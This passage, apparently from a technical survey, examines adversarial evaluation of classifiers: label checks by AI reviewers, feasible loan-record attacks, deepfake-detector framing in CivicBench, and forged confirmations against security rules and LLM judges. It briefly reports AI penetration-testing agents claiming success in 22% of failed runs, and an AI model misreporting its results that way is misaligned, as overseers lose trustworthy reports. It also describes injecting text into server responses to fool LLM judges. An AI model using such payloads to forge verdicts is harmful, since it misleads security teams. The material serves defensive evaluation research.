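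Hu and colleagues checked the reviewers against another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which labelled 52 of the altered questions. The first pass agreed with Claude on 75.0% of them. That sounds respectable, but two reviewers who both approve most questions will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where p is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the first pass it was 0.14, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. The strict pass reached 0.41. Even that figure may be flattering, because Hu and colleagues had used the same 52 labels to adjust the instructions for the strict pass.

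Many of the original answers also come from AI. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer is the one Jev itself gave consistently over ten runs. A panel of three AI agents that did not see Jev's answers agreed with 98.8% of the labels that originally came from Jev, so few of them are likely to be plainly wrong. But people reviewed or settled only 185 of the 862.

Human review is practical at a smaller scale. In *EST-PRM* (2026), a test of models that score the reasoning in mathematical solutions, three graduate researchers independently checked 500 altered solutions without knowing which attack had produced them or what score the model had given. Their agreement was 0.82 by Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. Checking is easier in mathematics, where it is usually clear whether a final answer has changed, than for questions about a customer's intentions, which leave more room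 for judgment.

A high approval rate from AI reviewers is weak evidence that altered inputs keep their correct answers unless the reviewers' criteria are known to be strict. *S1-Evo* (2026), another study of attacks on typed decision models, had three AI judges examine 400 successful attacks, and on average they found that 96.75% preserved the correct answer. Hu and colleagues also approved most questions in their first pass, but then rejected more than a thousand of those under stricter criteria.

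Better reviewers cannot settle every case, because inputs optimised against the classifier may have no agreed correct answer when the label is fuzzy, such as "intentionally misaligned" applied to records of an AI agent's behaviour.

### Loan records that could exist

Hu and colleagues ran the attack without restricting it to valid alterations, then discarded the invalid results. If they had searched only among valid alterations, they might have fooled Jev on some of the questions whose altered versions they discarded. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference can matter for the feasibility check, using models that detect payment fraud or predict which loans will go unpaid.

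A loan record has to be consistent with itself. Given the amount borrowed A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t, the monthly instalment must be

A × r(1 + r)ᵗ ÷ ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

An attack that adjusts each number separately almost always breaks this rule, and a lender's software could reject the record before it reached the model. When Zeng and colleagues ran such an attack on a neural network and then filtered out the impossible records, an average of 3.7 successful alterations remained. When they recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack, the average rose to 2,071.0. It rose to 2,832.3 when they also barred the attack from changing fields that a borrower cannot control, such as those from a credit bureau. The model and the numerical budget were the same throughout. A tester who had only filtered the records would have concluded that the model was almost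 impossible to fool with a realistic one.

The paper's figures suggest that the attacker did better with fewer fields to change because barring the extra fields prevented changes that broke other rules, while hardly affecting the number of successful alterations. With the instalment rule alone, 73.2% of the successful alterations were feasible, which implies a total of about 2,829. With both restrictions, the attacker found 2,832.

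On a set of online payments, the same restriction had the opposite effect. Requiring valid categories, so that a card type could not be half Visa and half Mastercard, gave 93.7 feasible successes, and barring changes to fields outside the attacker's control reduced this to 4.3. The model evidently relied heavily on those fields. A feasibility check therefore has to cover both whether the record could exist and whether this attacker could produce it.

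Zeng and colleagues count prediction changes in either direction, so their totals mix false alarms with misses. An altered record can also satisfy their rules without keeping its correct answer. For example, a record with a larger loan and a correctly recalculated instalment is feasible, but the borrower may really be more likely to default. In that case, a model that changes its prediction is right.

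### Fixing the budget before the results

Suppose a detector flags 2% of harmless messages when an attacker may insert one word, 9% with two words, 48% with five and 96% with ten. The detector's maker could report the 2% and a competitor the 96%, and both figures would be accurate. If the tester has to choose the budget, meaning the number of words the attacker may insert, before seeing these rates, nobody can choose it to get the result they want.

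Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used a fixed rule for a similar purpose. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all changes to an image's pixel values, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. Shirian and colleagues kept this budget fixed and also capped each individual change, trying six caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each combination of attack and model, they selected the smallest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. They fixed that choice before running any of the follow-up experiments that tested their explanation.

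In one of Shirian and colleagues' tests, an attack on an image classifier succeeded on 63.50% of images with no cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. The rule selected 4/255, but a tester free to choose afterwards could have quoted whichever rate suited the argument. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that a larger budget never lowers the success rate, since every change allowed under a cap is also allowed without one. These rates fail that check, which Shirian and colleagues attribute to limited searching. On a different classifier with the same pattern, repeating the attack five times halved the gap.

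The follow-up experiments included another comparison of limits applied during and after an attack. When Shirian and colleagues enforced a limit at every step, the attack succeeded on 91.94% of images, compared with 3.83% when they let it run freely and trimmed the large changes to the same limit afterwards. Before adding up the results, they also measured every altered image numerically to check whether it was within the limit, a check that Fort found missing elsewhere.

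Their rule depends on success rates, because it selects a cap from the main set of results. It works because it leaves nothing to choose once those results are in. A dated public record of the rule would let readers confirm that it was set before the results.

The order matters for the label check too. The strict review in JevAdvBench came after Hu and colleagues knew which questions had fooled a model, which is too late for an audited budget. A tester who cannot review every altered input can draw a random sample from all of them, successful or not, and have reviewers judge it without seeing how the detector responded.

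## CivicBench: real political video altered to be flagged as AI-generated

In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated political video by making pixels very slightly brighter or darker. They altered generated clips so that detectors would accept them as real, which they call evasion, and real clips so that detectors would flag them as generated, which they call framing. A framed clip is an adversarial false alarm. The correct label is easier to preserve here than when adding a sentence to a customer's message, which may change how a service should answer it, because such faint changes do not turn a genuine video into a fake.

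Once convincing fakes are common, people can dismiss genuine recordings as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In a 2025 case that Cakiroglu and colleagues cite, White House staff confirmed that footage taken there was genuine, but the US president then dismissed it as the work of AI. His claim would have been harder to rebut if a widely used detector had also flagged the video.

### The clips and the budget

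CivicBench has 10,800 generated clips and 2,632 real ones. Eight freely available video models each rendered the same 1,350 descriptions of scenes such as speeches, press briefings and protests. The politicians, parties and countries are invented, so researchers can share the clips without spreading fakes of real people. Just under a third of the real clips show demonstrations. Nearly all the rest are official footage from the Kremlin, the US Senate, the State Department and the White House.

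In a final audit, Cakiroglu and colleagues removed 14 clips of AI-animated portraits that the White House had uploaded. The clips had been labeled as real, so the test would have counted a false alarm if a detector had correctly flagged one.

An ordinary video file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on this scale is a gray level. The budgets were 1, 2 and 4 gray levels. With a budget of 2, the attacker may change a value of 120 to anything from 118 to 122, and may alter every pixel in every frame this way. Even 4 levels is less than 2% of the scale. Struppek and colleagues forged photographs to match a NeuralHash code, and the largest changes in a typical one were about ten times as large.

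The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with 100 steps. The others were Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size and restarts five times, and Square, which changes random square patches and needs only the detector's scores. An attack counted only if the clip crossed the threshold after being saved with whole-number pixel values.

### False alarms before any attack

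Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five of the six published detectors on a general collection of real and generated video, with thresholds set to flag 5% of real clips. At those thresholds, the five flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of CivicBench's real clips, and between 15.9% and 25.9% of clips from State Department briefings. Nobody had altered these clips to cause a false alarm. The 5% rate held for footage like that used to set the thresholds, which differs from political footage.

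Two detectors that measure change between frames gave White House clips sampled at 7.5 frames per second about the same scores as generated clips, so part of the problem was unrelated to what the clips showed.

Similar errors occur outside the laboratory. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's AI detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Rawad Baroud, who runs the detection company ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing and compression can cause detectors to flag real images. Blur, high contrast and unusual lighting, which are common in news photographs from war zones, can do the same.

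To separate such errors from the damage done by an attack, Cakiroglu and colleagues reset every threshold so that each detector flagged 5% of CivicBench's unaltered real clips. Because they used clean clips, the reset does not hide false alarms as refitting after an attack does. But a detector in use would keep its old threshold. Every detector that had an old threshold had flagged more than 5% of the unaltered real clips with it, so the old threshold was lower than the new one. Any altered clip that reaches the new threshold would also have reached the old one, so the false-alarm rates under attack are, if anything, too low for these detectors as deployed.

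### False alarms under attack

The table gives the share of generated clips each detector catches without an attack, then the share of real clips it flags after framing.

| Detector | Fakes caught, no attack | Real clips flagged, 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | 36.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ReStraV | 0.9% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| D3 | 2.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
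| STREAM | 30.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| STREAM-MV | 11.1% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| MV-MobileNet | 8.6% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 56.5% |
| Mavali, encoder R2 | 38.1% | 26.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% |
| Mavali, encoder R4 | 39.4% | 21.7% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| Mavali, encoder Δ-CLIP | 18.2% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| Shahjahan | 23.3% | 91.3% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 22.2% |

The first six are the published detectors. Four of them flagged every framed clip, or all but one, at the smallest budget. The next four are versions of image detectors built to resist attacks. Mavali and colleagues apply a simple scoring rule to the output of an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and CivicBench tries three encoders already trained on attacked images. Tau-Anchor is Cakiroglu and colleagues' own detector.

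Resistance to one attack did not bring resistance to the other. In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) assumed attackers who want to pass off synthetic images as real, and never claimed that their detector would withstand framing. On CivicBench, framing at 1 gray level made it flag 91.3% of real clips as AI-generated. It also did badly against evasion. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports a similar failure for still images, where a PGD attack made a detector called UFD misjudge every image, real or fake, though UFD had been right only 48.75% of the time before the attack.

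Most of these rates come from only 69 real clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues computed confidence intervals by bootstrap, redrawing the sample many times and recording how much the rate varied. For a detector that flagged all 69 clips, every redrawn sample also gives 100%, so the published interval runs from 100% to 100%. An exact binomial interval, which treats the clips as independent, runs from about 95% to 100%, still a near-total failure. The interval for MV-MobileNet at 1 gray level is much wider, from 23.2% to 46.4%.

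The Mavali detector on Δ-CLIP has the lowest rates in the table, but it catches only 18.2% of fakes. With the threshold from its training, it flags 35.1% of real clips before any attack, including 91.5% of those from the State Department. Its new threshold is so high that few clips, real or fake, reach it, so its low rates, like Net Prowler's, are weak evidence of robustness.

### Whether framing survives an upload

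The attacks changed the 11 frames that a detector reads from each clip, after the program had scaled them to 512 by 512 pixels. When a real attacker uploads a video, the platform usually compresses it again, which can erase faint changes. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore re-encoded the successfully attacked clips. At a common encoder's default quality, STREAM still flagged 53% of the clips that the attack had made it flag. After a harsher conversion, which shrank the video to 360 pixels high, it flagged 20%.

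A further test modeled an attacker who expects the conversion. The Square attack scored each trial clip after conversion and kept the changes that still worked. At 4 gray levels, it caused STREAM to flag 38% of real clips as AI-generated, while Tau-Anchor flagged only the 5% that it had already flagged after conversion alone. The rates near 100% in the table apply to video that reaches the detector unconverted, so the risk is probably lower on a platform that converts its videos.

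### Margin and reach

Whether an attack can frame a clip depends on two quantities. The margin of a real clip x is how far its score s(x) lies below the threshold τ:

ρ(x) = τ − s(x)

The reach is the most that any permitted change could raise the score:

r(x, ε) = max [s(x′) − s(x)], taken over every clip x′ that differs from x by at most ε gray levels in each pixel

The clip stays unflagged, whatever the attacker does within the budget, if and only if

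ρ(x) > r(x, ε)

The highest score the attacker can reach is s(x) + r(x, ε), and the detector flags the clip if that sum is at least τ. Subtracting s(x) from both sides gives the condition r(x, ε) ≥ τ − s(x). Cakiroglu and colleagues mostly state it for detectors with a linear final step, where they divide both sides by the length of the weight vector, which changes only the units.

Suppose a real clip has a margin of 0.6, and an attacker with a budget of 1 gray level can raise its score by at most 0.2. If the reach grows in proportion to the budget, it is 0.4 at 2 levels, and the detector still does not flag the clip. At 3 levels it is 0.6, which brings the score exactly to the threshold, and the detector flags it. This is the clip's break budget:

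break budget = ρ(x) ÷ r(x, 1) = 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 gray levels

The reach cannot shrink as the budget grows, but it need not grow in proportion. For the detectors built on Δ-CLIP, it roughly did, with the median reach at 4 gray levels between 3.8 and 4.4 times the reach at 1. The results of an attack at 1 level could therefore be used to predict the results at 4. For Tau-Anchor, framing was predicted to succeed on 14% of the real clips not already flagged, and it succeeded on 15%. Across the tested detectors and both directions of attack, the predictions were within 11 percentage points of the measured rates.

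A larger margin or a smaller reach can make a detector more robust, and the reach made more difference. On generated clips from the general collection, the CLIP probe and the Mavali detector on Δ-CLIP had about the same margin, but the reach was 132 times smaller for the Mavali detector. The two detectors differ mainly in their encoders.

### Why a search underestimates the reach

The condition uses the true reach, which is the largest increase in the detector's score that any permitted change can produce. There are far too many permitted changes to try them all, because each clip has millions of pixel values and a budget of 1 lets each one go down, stay the same or go up. PGD instead follows the detector's gradients to one promising altered clip, and the increase in that clip's score is a lower bound on the reach.

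The example clip's margin is 0.6. If PGD raises its score by 0.5, the attack fails, but this shows only that the reach is at least 0.5, and some other change within the budget might have raised the score by 0.7. If PGD raises the score by 0.65, the detector flags the altered clip, and anyone can confirm this by running the detector on it. Apart from sampling error, the measured false-alarm rate can therefore be too low for the budget but not too high, so a rate of 100% is firmer evidence than a rate of 14%.

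In a separate test with generated clips and a budget of 8 gray levels, Cakiroglu and colleagues used a 30-step PGD search to estimate the reach and predict which clips Tau-Anchor would keep flagged. The predictions were right for 82.1% of the clips. In every wrong prediction, they expected the clip to stay flagged, but an attack got it unflagged.

The results for the two detectors that use motion vectors, STREAM-MV and MV-MobileNet, need particular caution. A video encoder saves space by describing each block of a frame in terms of the most similar block in the previous frame, and the motion vector records the offset between them. Choosing the best match is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so PGD can attack these detectors only through an approximation. Cakiroglu and colleagues also searched through the real encoder, using 1,000 trials per budget. The detectors' framing rates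 of 34.8% and 76.8% at 1 gray level may partly reflect how hard the search is.

The vectors are fragile because the encoder's best and second-best matches are often nearly tied. The encoder compares blocks by their average difference in pixel values. If every pixel in both frames can change by up to ε, each average can move by at most 2ε, so the gap between the two matches can shrink by at most 4ε. A vector is safe if its gap is larger than that. In CivicBench's real clips, the median gap was 0.34 gray levels, and only 10.9% of blocks were safe at a budget of 1. These results give no reason to trust the lower rates, though they don't prove that an attacker can change enough vectors in the right direction to get a real clip flagged as AI-generated.

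### Break budgets below one gray level

For STREAM, the median break budget of real clips was 0.26 gray levels. No attacker can make a change that small in an ordinary video file, because the smallest possible change to a pixel is one whole level. A pixel value of 120.26 becomes 120 when the program saves it.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats the same problem in still images. The attack calculates fractional changes, then rounds every pixel value to a whole number. If rounding makes the attack fail, it searches for a better whole-number image by changing one pixel value at a time. The published success rates count only images that work after rounding. Rounding hardly affects attacks that make large changes, but it can undo one that changes pixel values by about one level.

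Cakiroglu and colleagues measured the reach at 1 gray level and extrapolated downward to get the figure of 0.26. A budget of one level therefore gives the attacker almost four times the reach needed to frame the typical clip. Since the budget limits the size of each change and not the number of pixels changed, the attacker could perhaps leave many pixels alone, though nobody measured how many. The figure also distinguishes detectors that look identical in the main table. Detectors with break budgets of 0.26 and 0.9 would both flag every framed clip at 1 gray level, but the second would be much closer to withstanding the attack.

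### How Cakiroglu and colleagues trained Tau-Anchor

Tau-Anchor encodes each of a clip's 11 frames with the Δ-CLIP encoder, averages the results and computes a score from the average. Cakiroglu and colleagues retrained only the last four of the encoder's 32 blocks, so that most of it kept what it had learned from attacked images. They used about 12,000 clips from the general collection and none from CivicBench, and they fixed all the settings before building CivicBench.

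In each training step, they attacked the clips in both directions. They shifted every pixel value at random by up to 4 gray levels, then moved it 2 levels in the direction that most increased the detector's error, without exceeding 4 in total. The training penalised wrong answers on both the clean and the attacked versions. It also penalised attacked fakes that ended up below the threshold or only just above it:

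penalty = log(1 + e^((κ − ρ)/κ))

Here ρ is the fake's margin after the attack, meaning its distance above the threshold, and κ is the target margin, 0.15. The penalty is about 0.69 when the margin equals the target, rises as the margin shrinks and approaches zero for fakes far above the threshold. The program re-estimated the threshold every 100 steps from the scores of 256 real training clips.

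This penalty protects the detection of fakes and affects false alarms indirectly. On 109 real clips, framing at 4 gray levels produced a false-alarm rate of 21.1% with the penalty and 25.7% without it. Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to attacked real clips, having first written down the conditions for keeping the change. The false-alarm rate fell from 14.1% to 11.4% at 2 gray levels, which was not statistically significant, and rose from 22.2% to 24.3% at 4 gray levels. Evasion at 4 gray levels succeeded on 29.3% of the attacked fakes, up from 20.1%. The change did not meet the conditions, so they dropped it.

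The low framing rate comes more from the encoder and from training on attacked clips than from the penalty. At 2 gray levels, the full detector flagged 13.8% of the 109 real clips, while a version trained without attacks or the penalty flagged 20.2%. A standard form of adversarial training on the same encoder gave 14.7%, not significantly different from the full detector's rate.

### How far the 14% can be trusted

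Cakiroglu and colleagues altered 185 real clips to try to make the Tau-Anchor detector flag them as AI-generated. The detector flagged 15 of the clips (8%) before they were altered. That is above the 5% target, partly because the sample contains too many clips of legislatures, where false alarms on unaltered video are most common. At 2 gray levels, the attack got another 11 clips flagged, for a total of 26 of 185 (14.1%). The attack success rate, which excludes the first 15, was 11 of 170 (6.5%).

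The 14.1% rate has a 95% confidence interval of 9.2% to 19.1%. At 4 gray levels the rate was 22.2%, with an interval of 16.3% to 28.3%. These intervals account for sampling variation in the clips, but not for the possibility that a better attack exists.

Stronger attacks have so far framed no clip that PGD missed. This held for Auto-PGD at 4 gray levels, and for Auto-PGD and Square together at all three budgets, but the second test covered only 20 real clips, too few to rule out a modest improvement. The published detectors were tested with all three attacks on every clip and Tau-Anchor was not, so the comparison slightly favours Tau-Anchor. These attacks give only lower bounds on the reach, and a guarantee would need an upper bound.

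On 71 official statements from another collection, Tau-Anchor's false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 18% at 2 gray levels and 25% at 4. Four of the published detectors flagged every statement at 1 gray level. On 40 real clips from the general collection that Tau-Anchor had not flagged, framing succeeded on 5% at 2 gray levels and 45% at 8. Cakiroglu and colleagues did not test framing by changes that viewers can see but would accept as ordinary, such as the blur and high contrast that Baroud linked to false alarms on war photographs.

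## Automated security testing: false confirmations as the attacker controls more of the evidence

A security-testing program attacks a company's own website to find weaknesses before criminals do. After each attempt, it decides whether the attack worked, usually from the server's response. Such programs make mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, checked 360 runs of AI systems that try to break into a target. The systems reported 132 successes, but only 69 were real, so they claimed success in 63 of the 291 failed runs (22%).

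Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, used a tool made by Shamim's employer to measure how easily someone could deliberately cause this kind of error. Their budget limits how much of the server's response the attacker may write, whereas the budget in CivicBench limits how far each pixel may change.

### The attacker's share of the response

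The tool probes a server for a suspected weakness, and a decider then uses the response to decide whether to confirm it. The decider is either a fixed rule or an AI judge, which is a language model asked for a verdict. If a rule accepts a finding, the tool labels it "confirmed by observation" and reports it as fact, but it treats a judge's verdict as an opinion. A false alarm in this system is a false confirmation, in which the decider confirms a weakness that the server does not have.

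One rule checks for servers that send sensitive data to visitors who have not logged in. It confirms the weakness if the response contains any of twelve listed terms. An attacker who can put text in the response can falsely trigger a confirmation by adding one of these terms, even if the server exposes no sensitive data. The attacker might be a customer whose text appears in a shared service's responses, or someone who has broken into a system that supplies the server with data. If a company handles confirmed findings first, the attacker can move invented problems to the front of the queue.

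The budget α is the most text the attacker may add, as a share of the response's length. At 2%, an attacker can add 6 characters to a response of 300. The false-confirmation rate at that budget is

F(α) = (number of cases in N that some permitted payload gets confirmed) ÷ (number of cases in N)

or, in symbols,

F(α) = (1/|N|) × Σ 1[some p in P has |p| ≤ α|b(x)| and A(x ⊕ p) = confirm]

The sum runs over every case x in N, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true. A is the decider, b(x) is the text of the response, p is the payload (the attacker's added text), and x ⊕ p is the case with the payload added. P contains the permitted payloads, which range from single words and ordinary sentences to structured data and instructions addressed to an AI. A case counts if any payload from any family works, so the rate combines all the attacks rather than averaging them.

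N contains only the cases that the decider declined to confirm before the attack, which makes F(α) an attack success rate. Without this restriction, the rate can be very misleading. For example, one version of the sensitive-data rule looks for anything shaped like a password or key. It confirmed 80% of 161 cases with the most effective payload, but it had already confirmed 79% of them with no attack. A search for working payloads succeeded on 6 of the 34 cases that the rule had originally declined, or 18%.

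Some of the cases counted as harmless may contain a real flaw, because the answers treated as correct come from the tool's own rules and the responses come from applications deliberately built with weaknesses for training. Fujiyama and Shamim prepared fifty cases for two experts to label independently, but the experts had not yet labelled them. A few wrong labels could not explain a rise from 0% to 100%, though they could matter for the smaller rates.

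### Area, breakpoint and shape

Measuring F at several budgets gives a curve. Suppose a tester tries an invented decider on 100 cases at seven budgets:

| Budget | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False confirmations | 0% | 0% | 8% | 40% | 72% | 80% | 80% |

The rise is the difference between the highest and lowest rates, here 0.80. The normalised area is the area under the curve divided by the width of the budget range:

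area = (1/(α_max − α_min)) × ∫ F(α) dα

The area under the straight lines joining the points is 0.56. It would be 1 for a decider that failed on every case at every budget and 0 for one that never failed.

The breakpoint is the first tested budget at which the rate has completed at least half of its total rise. The total rise is 0.80, so the breakpoint is 30%, the first tested budget at which the rate has risen by at least 0.40.

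Fujiyama and Shamim classify a failure as sudden or gradual by measuring how much extra budget takes the curve from 10% to 90% of its rise. In the example, these levels are rates of 8% and 72%, which the curve reaches at budgets of 20% and 40%. The gap is 0.20 of the whole budget range. They call a curve a "cliff" if the gap is at most 0.25 and gradual if it is larger, so this decider fails suddenly.

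They apply this test only if the rise exceeds a noise floor, which depends on the number of cases n and the mean rate F̄:

ε = max(0.05, 2√(F̄(1 − F̄)/n), 2/n)

The mean of the seven rates is 0.40, so the middle term is 2√(0.40 × 0.60/100), or about 0.098. This is the largest of the three terms and therefore the noise floor, and the rise of 0.80 is well above it. A curve whose rise does not exceed its noise floor counts as flat. With only 12 cases the floor would be at least 0.17, so one or two false confirmations could not be mistaken for a trend.

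If the tester had left out three budgets and used only 0%, 10%, 50% and 100%, the rates would be 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%. The whole rise would fall between 10% and 50%, and the decider might have failed suddenly at 11% or weakened steadily up to 50%. The right verdict would be "unresolved", which Fujiyama and Shamim's procedure returns when the rise falls inside one wide interval. The area would still be 0.56, by coincidence, but the breakpoint would move from 30% to 50%, making the decider look much harder to fool.

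### How the rule and the judges compared

Fujiyama and Shamim ran the test at 13 budgets on 147 cases that every decider had declined before the attack. The eight judges were open models with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

| Decider | Area | Rise | Breakpoint | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 0.980 | 100% | 2% | sudden |
| llama3.1:8b | 0.372 | 84.0% | 50% | sudden |
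| mistral:7b | 0.332 | 67.6% | 50% | gradual |
| gemma2:9b | 0.293 | 44.8% | 10% | gradual |
| phi4:14b | 0.199 | 53.6% | 50% | sudden |
| qwen2.5:14b | 0.090 | 22.2% | 60% | sudden |
| deepseek-coder:6.7b | 0.003 | 2.6% | none | flat |
| qwen2.5-coder:7b | 0.002 | 2.6% | none | flat |
| deepseek-coder-v2:16b | 0.000 | 0.9% | none | flat |
| Majority of six judges | 0.106 | 26.7% | 50% | sudden |

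No decider confirmed any of these cases before the attack, so each decider's rise equals the highest rate it reached. The rule failed on every case, and its breakpoint of 2% is about six characters in a typical 314-character response.

The study gives no confidence intervals for these rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples, because the normal approximation breaks down badly when every case succeeds or every case fails. Wilson's formula puts the rule's rate between 97.5% and 100% if all 147 cases count. Some cases seem to be missing for the judges. One case in 147 is 0.7% and two are 1.4%, so the 0.9% for deepseek-coder-v2 must have a different denominator. It would fit one case in about 110, which gives an interval of roughly 0.2% to 5%.

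The breakpoints are hard to compare because each marks the halfway point of that decider's own rise. The rule had already failed on at least half of the cases at 2%, while qwen2.5:14b may have failed on only 11% at its breakpoint of 60%. Fujiyama and Shamim summarise the judges by a median breakpoint of 50%, which leaves out the three judges whose curves stayed flat.

Other researchers have found AI judges much easier to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that grade answers to questions, and one of them accepted a single blank space as correct 66.8% of the time on a set of mathematics problems. When Fujiyama and Shamim tried this kind of short input on five security judges, with ten cases each, three judges were never fooled and the worst was fooled twice. But zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, and the inputs were designed for a different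 task. An attack fitted to the judge can succeed far more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic graders, describes one that searches a judge's output probabilities for words that will fool it. This attack raised the rate of wrongly accepted answers above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

### Searching for the shortest payload

The curve uses a fixed list of payloads, so each point on it is only a lower bound, as with the attacks in CivicBench. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore also searched for the shortest payload that works in each case:

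b*(x) = the smallest |p| for which A(x ⊕ p) = confirm

The search generates payloads from seven families until one succeeds, then shortens that payload for as long as it still succeeds. The final length is an upper bound on the minimum an attacker needs. If the search stops at 20 characters, there may still be a working 12-character payload that it never tried.

When a rule searches for listed words, anyone with the source code can find the fewest characters needed to trigger it by reading the list. Three characters were enough to trigger the sensitive-data rule in 88% of 161 cases. A plain sentence stating that the response contained no password worked equally often, because the rule matches the word regardless of context. Stricter versions of the rule, which require a sensitive field or a field with a real value, took 11 and 15 characters to trigger and gave false confirmations in 83% of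 cases.

A judge has no list to read, so its true minimum remains unknown. The search on four judges, with 12 cases each, still gave a very different picture from the curve:

| Judge | Highest rate on the curve | Fooled by the search | Median shortest payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.1:8b | 84.0% | 9 of 12 | 20 characters |
| mistral:7b | 67.6% | 9 of 12 | 36 characters |
| qwen2.5:14b | 22.2% | 8 of 12 | 61 characters |
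| deepseek-coder-v2:16b | 0.9% | 8 of 12 | 79 characters |

The search fooled deepseek-coder-v2, the most robust of the eight judges according to the curve, in 8 of the 12 cases. It never needed more than 90 characters, or 29% of a typical response. Twelve cases are very few, and the statistics program introduced in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports nothing on fewer than 15. Even so, the interval for the success rate runs from 39% to 86%, far above 0.9%. The curve was flat because the list of payloads was poor, as one might have suspected from the check that success should approach 100% at large budgets.

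The same problem affects the headline comparison. Fooling the judges seems to take 25 times as much attacker-written text as fooling the rule when measured by breakpoint. The search puts the amount at 7 to 26 times the rule's three characters, and because the judges' figures are upper bounds, a better search could only narrow the gap. Rules probably still take less attacker-written text to fool than these judges, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

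We can measure how far an attack overshoots the smallest change that fools a classifier only where someone has proved what that minimum is. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved it for a very small network that classifies handwritten digits, in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. A standard attack found changes that were on average within about 12% of the minimum, but in many cases the minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the change the attack found. The attack had got stuck at a solution that no small adjustment could improve, and restarting from random points did not help much.

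### What a curve adds, and how the choice of budgets can mislead

Reporting a whole curve of error against budget prevents anyone from picking the one budget that suits them, and it shows readers where the ranking of two deciders reverses. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four methods of training image classifiers to resist attack. At a budget of 1/255 of the brightness range, the classifier trained on attacked images had the lowest error of the four, 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest, 92%. They also proved that, for any two sets of budgets with none in common, there can be two classifiers where one has lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has lower error at every budget in the second. Adding a few more budgets therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

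Such reversals are common in practice. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 classifiers at ten budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places under one measure of distance. They build their own curves from minimum searches. Once a tester has an estimate of b*(x) for every case, the rate at any budget is simply the share of cases in which b*(x) fits within it:

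F(α) = share of cases with b*(x) ≤ α|b(x)|

This avoids the grid, and a better search can only raise the curve. Like the reach in CivicBench, the curve cannot fall as the budget grows.

In the security study, the spacing of the tested budgets affects which judge looks worst. In one summary table, gemma2:9b is worst, with an average rate of 29% over the 12 non-zero budgets, but llama3.1:8b is worst by area under the curve. The average weights every tested budget equally, and many of those budgets lie below 10%, where gemma2 had already begun to fail. The area corrects for this uneven spacing. (In the invented example, the average is 0.40 and the area is 0.56.) Both results can hold only if the two curves cross, with gemma2 weaker at some smaller budgets and llama3.1 weaker at larger ones.

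The area under the curve also has a drawback, because it gives budgets between 90% and 100% as much weight as those between 0% and 10%. A customer who controls one short field in a long response may never have a budget above 5%. Only the first part of the curve matters for that attacker, and a single number for the whole curve hides it.

### Evidence that the attacker cannot write

Nine of the tool's 15 checks were forgeable, and all nine rely on evidence the attacker can influence, such as the response's text, status code or timing. The other six resisted every attack because they rely on evidence outside the attacker's control. They may look for a secret value that the tester has just generated, wait for the server to contact the tester's own machine, or read the stored data back separately.

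Fujiyama and Shamim then used this distinction to predict the results for 16 checks they had not yet attacked, fixing the predictions in advance. Thirteen predictions were right under the original definition of the attacker's powers, and all 16 were right after they widened it to include adding a line break. In a public collection of scanner rules, they forged confirmations for 10,325 of the 10,340 rules they had predicted to be forgeable. Another 585 rules count as resistant by definition, because the attacker cannot write what those rules read.

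A hardened version of the tool confirms a finding only if at least one unforgeable check or two forgeable checks support it. The original tool confirmed 97% of 1,932 attacked responses, and the hardened version confirmed none. This is limited evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knew the new requirement would try to trigger two forgeable checks at once. The hardened version also confirmed only 18% of the 39 findings that the original had confirmed on unaltered responses. The original scores 100% on these findings by construction, because its rules supplied the labels.

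Fujiyama and Shamim prefer a third verdict that refers doubtful findings to a person. It missed none of the 39 findings and let no forged confirmation through, but it sent 97% of the attacked responses to an analyst. They consider this acceptable because it referred none of the unaltered harmless responses. But for an attacker who wants to waste analysts' time, a referral would work just as well as a forged confirmation, as with the maintenance monitor in ConfGuard.

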